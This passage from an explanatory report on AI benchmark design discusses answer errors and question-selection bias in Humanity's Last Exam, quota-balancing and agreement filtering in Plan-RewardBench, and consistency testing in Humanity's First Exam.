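If the models' scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, these gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a new wording or answer. Models therefore scored considerably lower on the original exam than they should have. GPT-5.2 had also been very confident in many of the answers it lost marks for. Checking questions where a model confidently disagrees with the reference answer can therefore help find errors in the exam, although a model that consistently makes the same mistake will also disagree confidently.

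The revision may have brought back some of the opposite bias. In the first check, Zhai and colleagues had several leading models try each question eight times and compared their answers with the reference. Models also helped with the revisions. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced them, they will have been more likely to judge a question sound when models could solve it, and to revise an answer towards the one that models gave.

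Keeping the 689 uncertain questions was a good decision for the same reason. Deleting them would have changed the exam's mix of subjects, because among the questions that failed the first check, uncertainty was far more common in physics, engineering and the humanities than in mathematics or biology. Each uncertain question has a note on why it is uncertain and what expertise would settle it.

These errors matter more now that models do well. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. If 15% of the exam's answers were still wrong and the model was marked down on all of those questions, they would account for more than half of its failures. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*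 includes HLE-Diamond in its current index and now classes the original exam as a legacy test.

Selecting questions because certain models fail them also biases the evaluation against those models, as Li showed in simulations. The bias can be severe when only one model is used for selection. Suppose two equally good models each reliably solve 30 of 100 questions, with 15 solved by both. If a developer keeps only the 70 questions the first model fails, the first model solves none of them and the second solves 15, or 21%.

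GPT-4o and o1, which were used to select the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, scored 2.7% and 8.0% on it, while GPT-5, which came out later, scored 25.3%. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model, so these scores don't show how much of the gap came from the selection. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the selection, scored only 8.5% on the text questions, so o1's disadvantage may have been modest. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the models used for selection out of the ranking.

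Weighting the questions on this exam can't give an estimate of a model's score on all the questions contributors submitted, because those that models answered reliably had almost no chance of being included. The organisers acknowledge that the low early scores were partly by design.

### Fixing the mix in advance

A developer can decide how many easy and hard items a test should have and fill each quota separately, instead of correcting the mix afterwards. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Agents via Planning* for Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well judges and reward models compare two records of an agent's work. Three model judges rated each record from 1 to 5, and the team took the median as its score. They then balanced close pairs, whose scores differed by one point, against clear pairs, whose scores differed by two or more.

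But the team filtered for agreement both before and after pairing the records. Before pairing, it sent records with conflicting scores for further review and discarded those that remained ambiguous. After pairing, another judge compared the two records directly, and the team kept the pair only if this verdict matched the label.

Suppose the last check confirms 95% of clear pairs and 70% of close ones. From 500 of each, 475 clear pairs and 350 close ones remain. The developer can restore the balance by setting a quota and adding more close pairs, but those must pass the same check, so the most disputed close pairs will still be missing.

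Two people compared the records in 291 pairs and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task). This suggests that the surviving pairs have fairly clear answers, but the audit didn't include the discarded ones. The main results don't show how much harder the close pairs were either, because their "easy" and "hard" columns refer to the complexity of the agent's task.

The benchmark also shows why equal quotas aren't always practical. It has 361 pairs about recovering from errors but only 51 about refusing unsafe requests, and Wang and colleagues found that forcing more examples into rare categories tended to produce artificial ones. Their overall score averages seven groups equally, so each safety pair counts about seven times as much as each recovery pair, and a single safety pair can change the safety score by about 2 points. Reporting each group's score with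 its number of pairs lets readers see how uncertain it is.

Quotas work better when they are based on something other than model judgments. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 prompts in 20 categories that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and grouped them into families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt, but succeeded consistently across a whole family only 85.8% of the time on average. Easy questions can therefore still separate strong models if the test requires consistency, so a test that has lost its hard questions still has some use.
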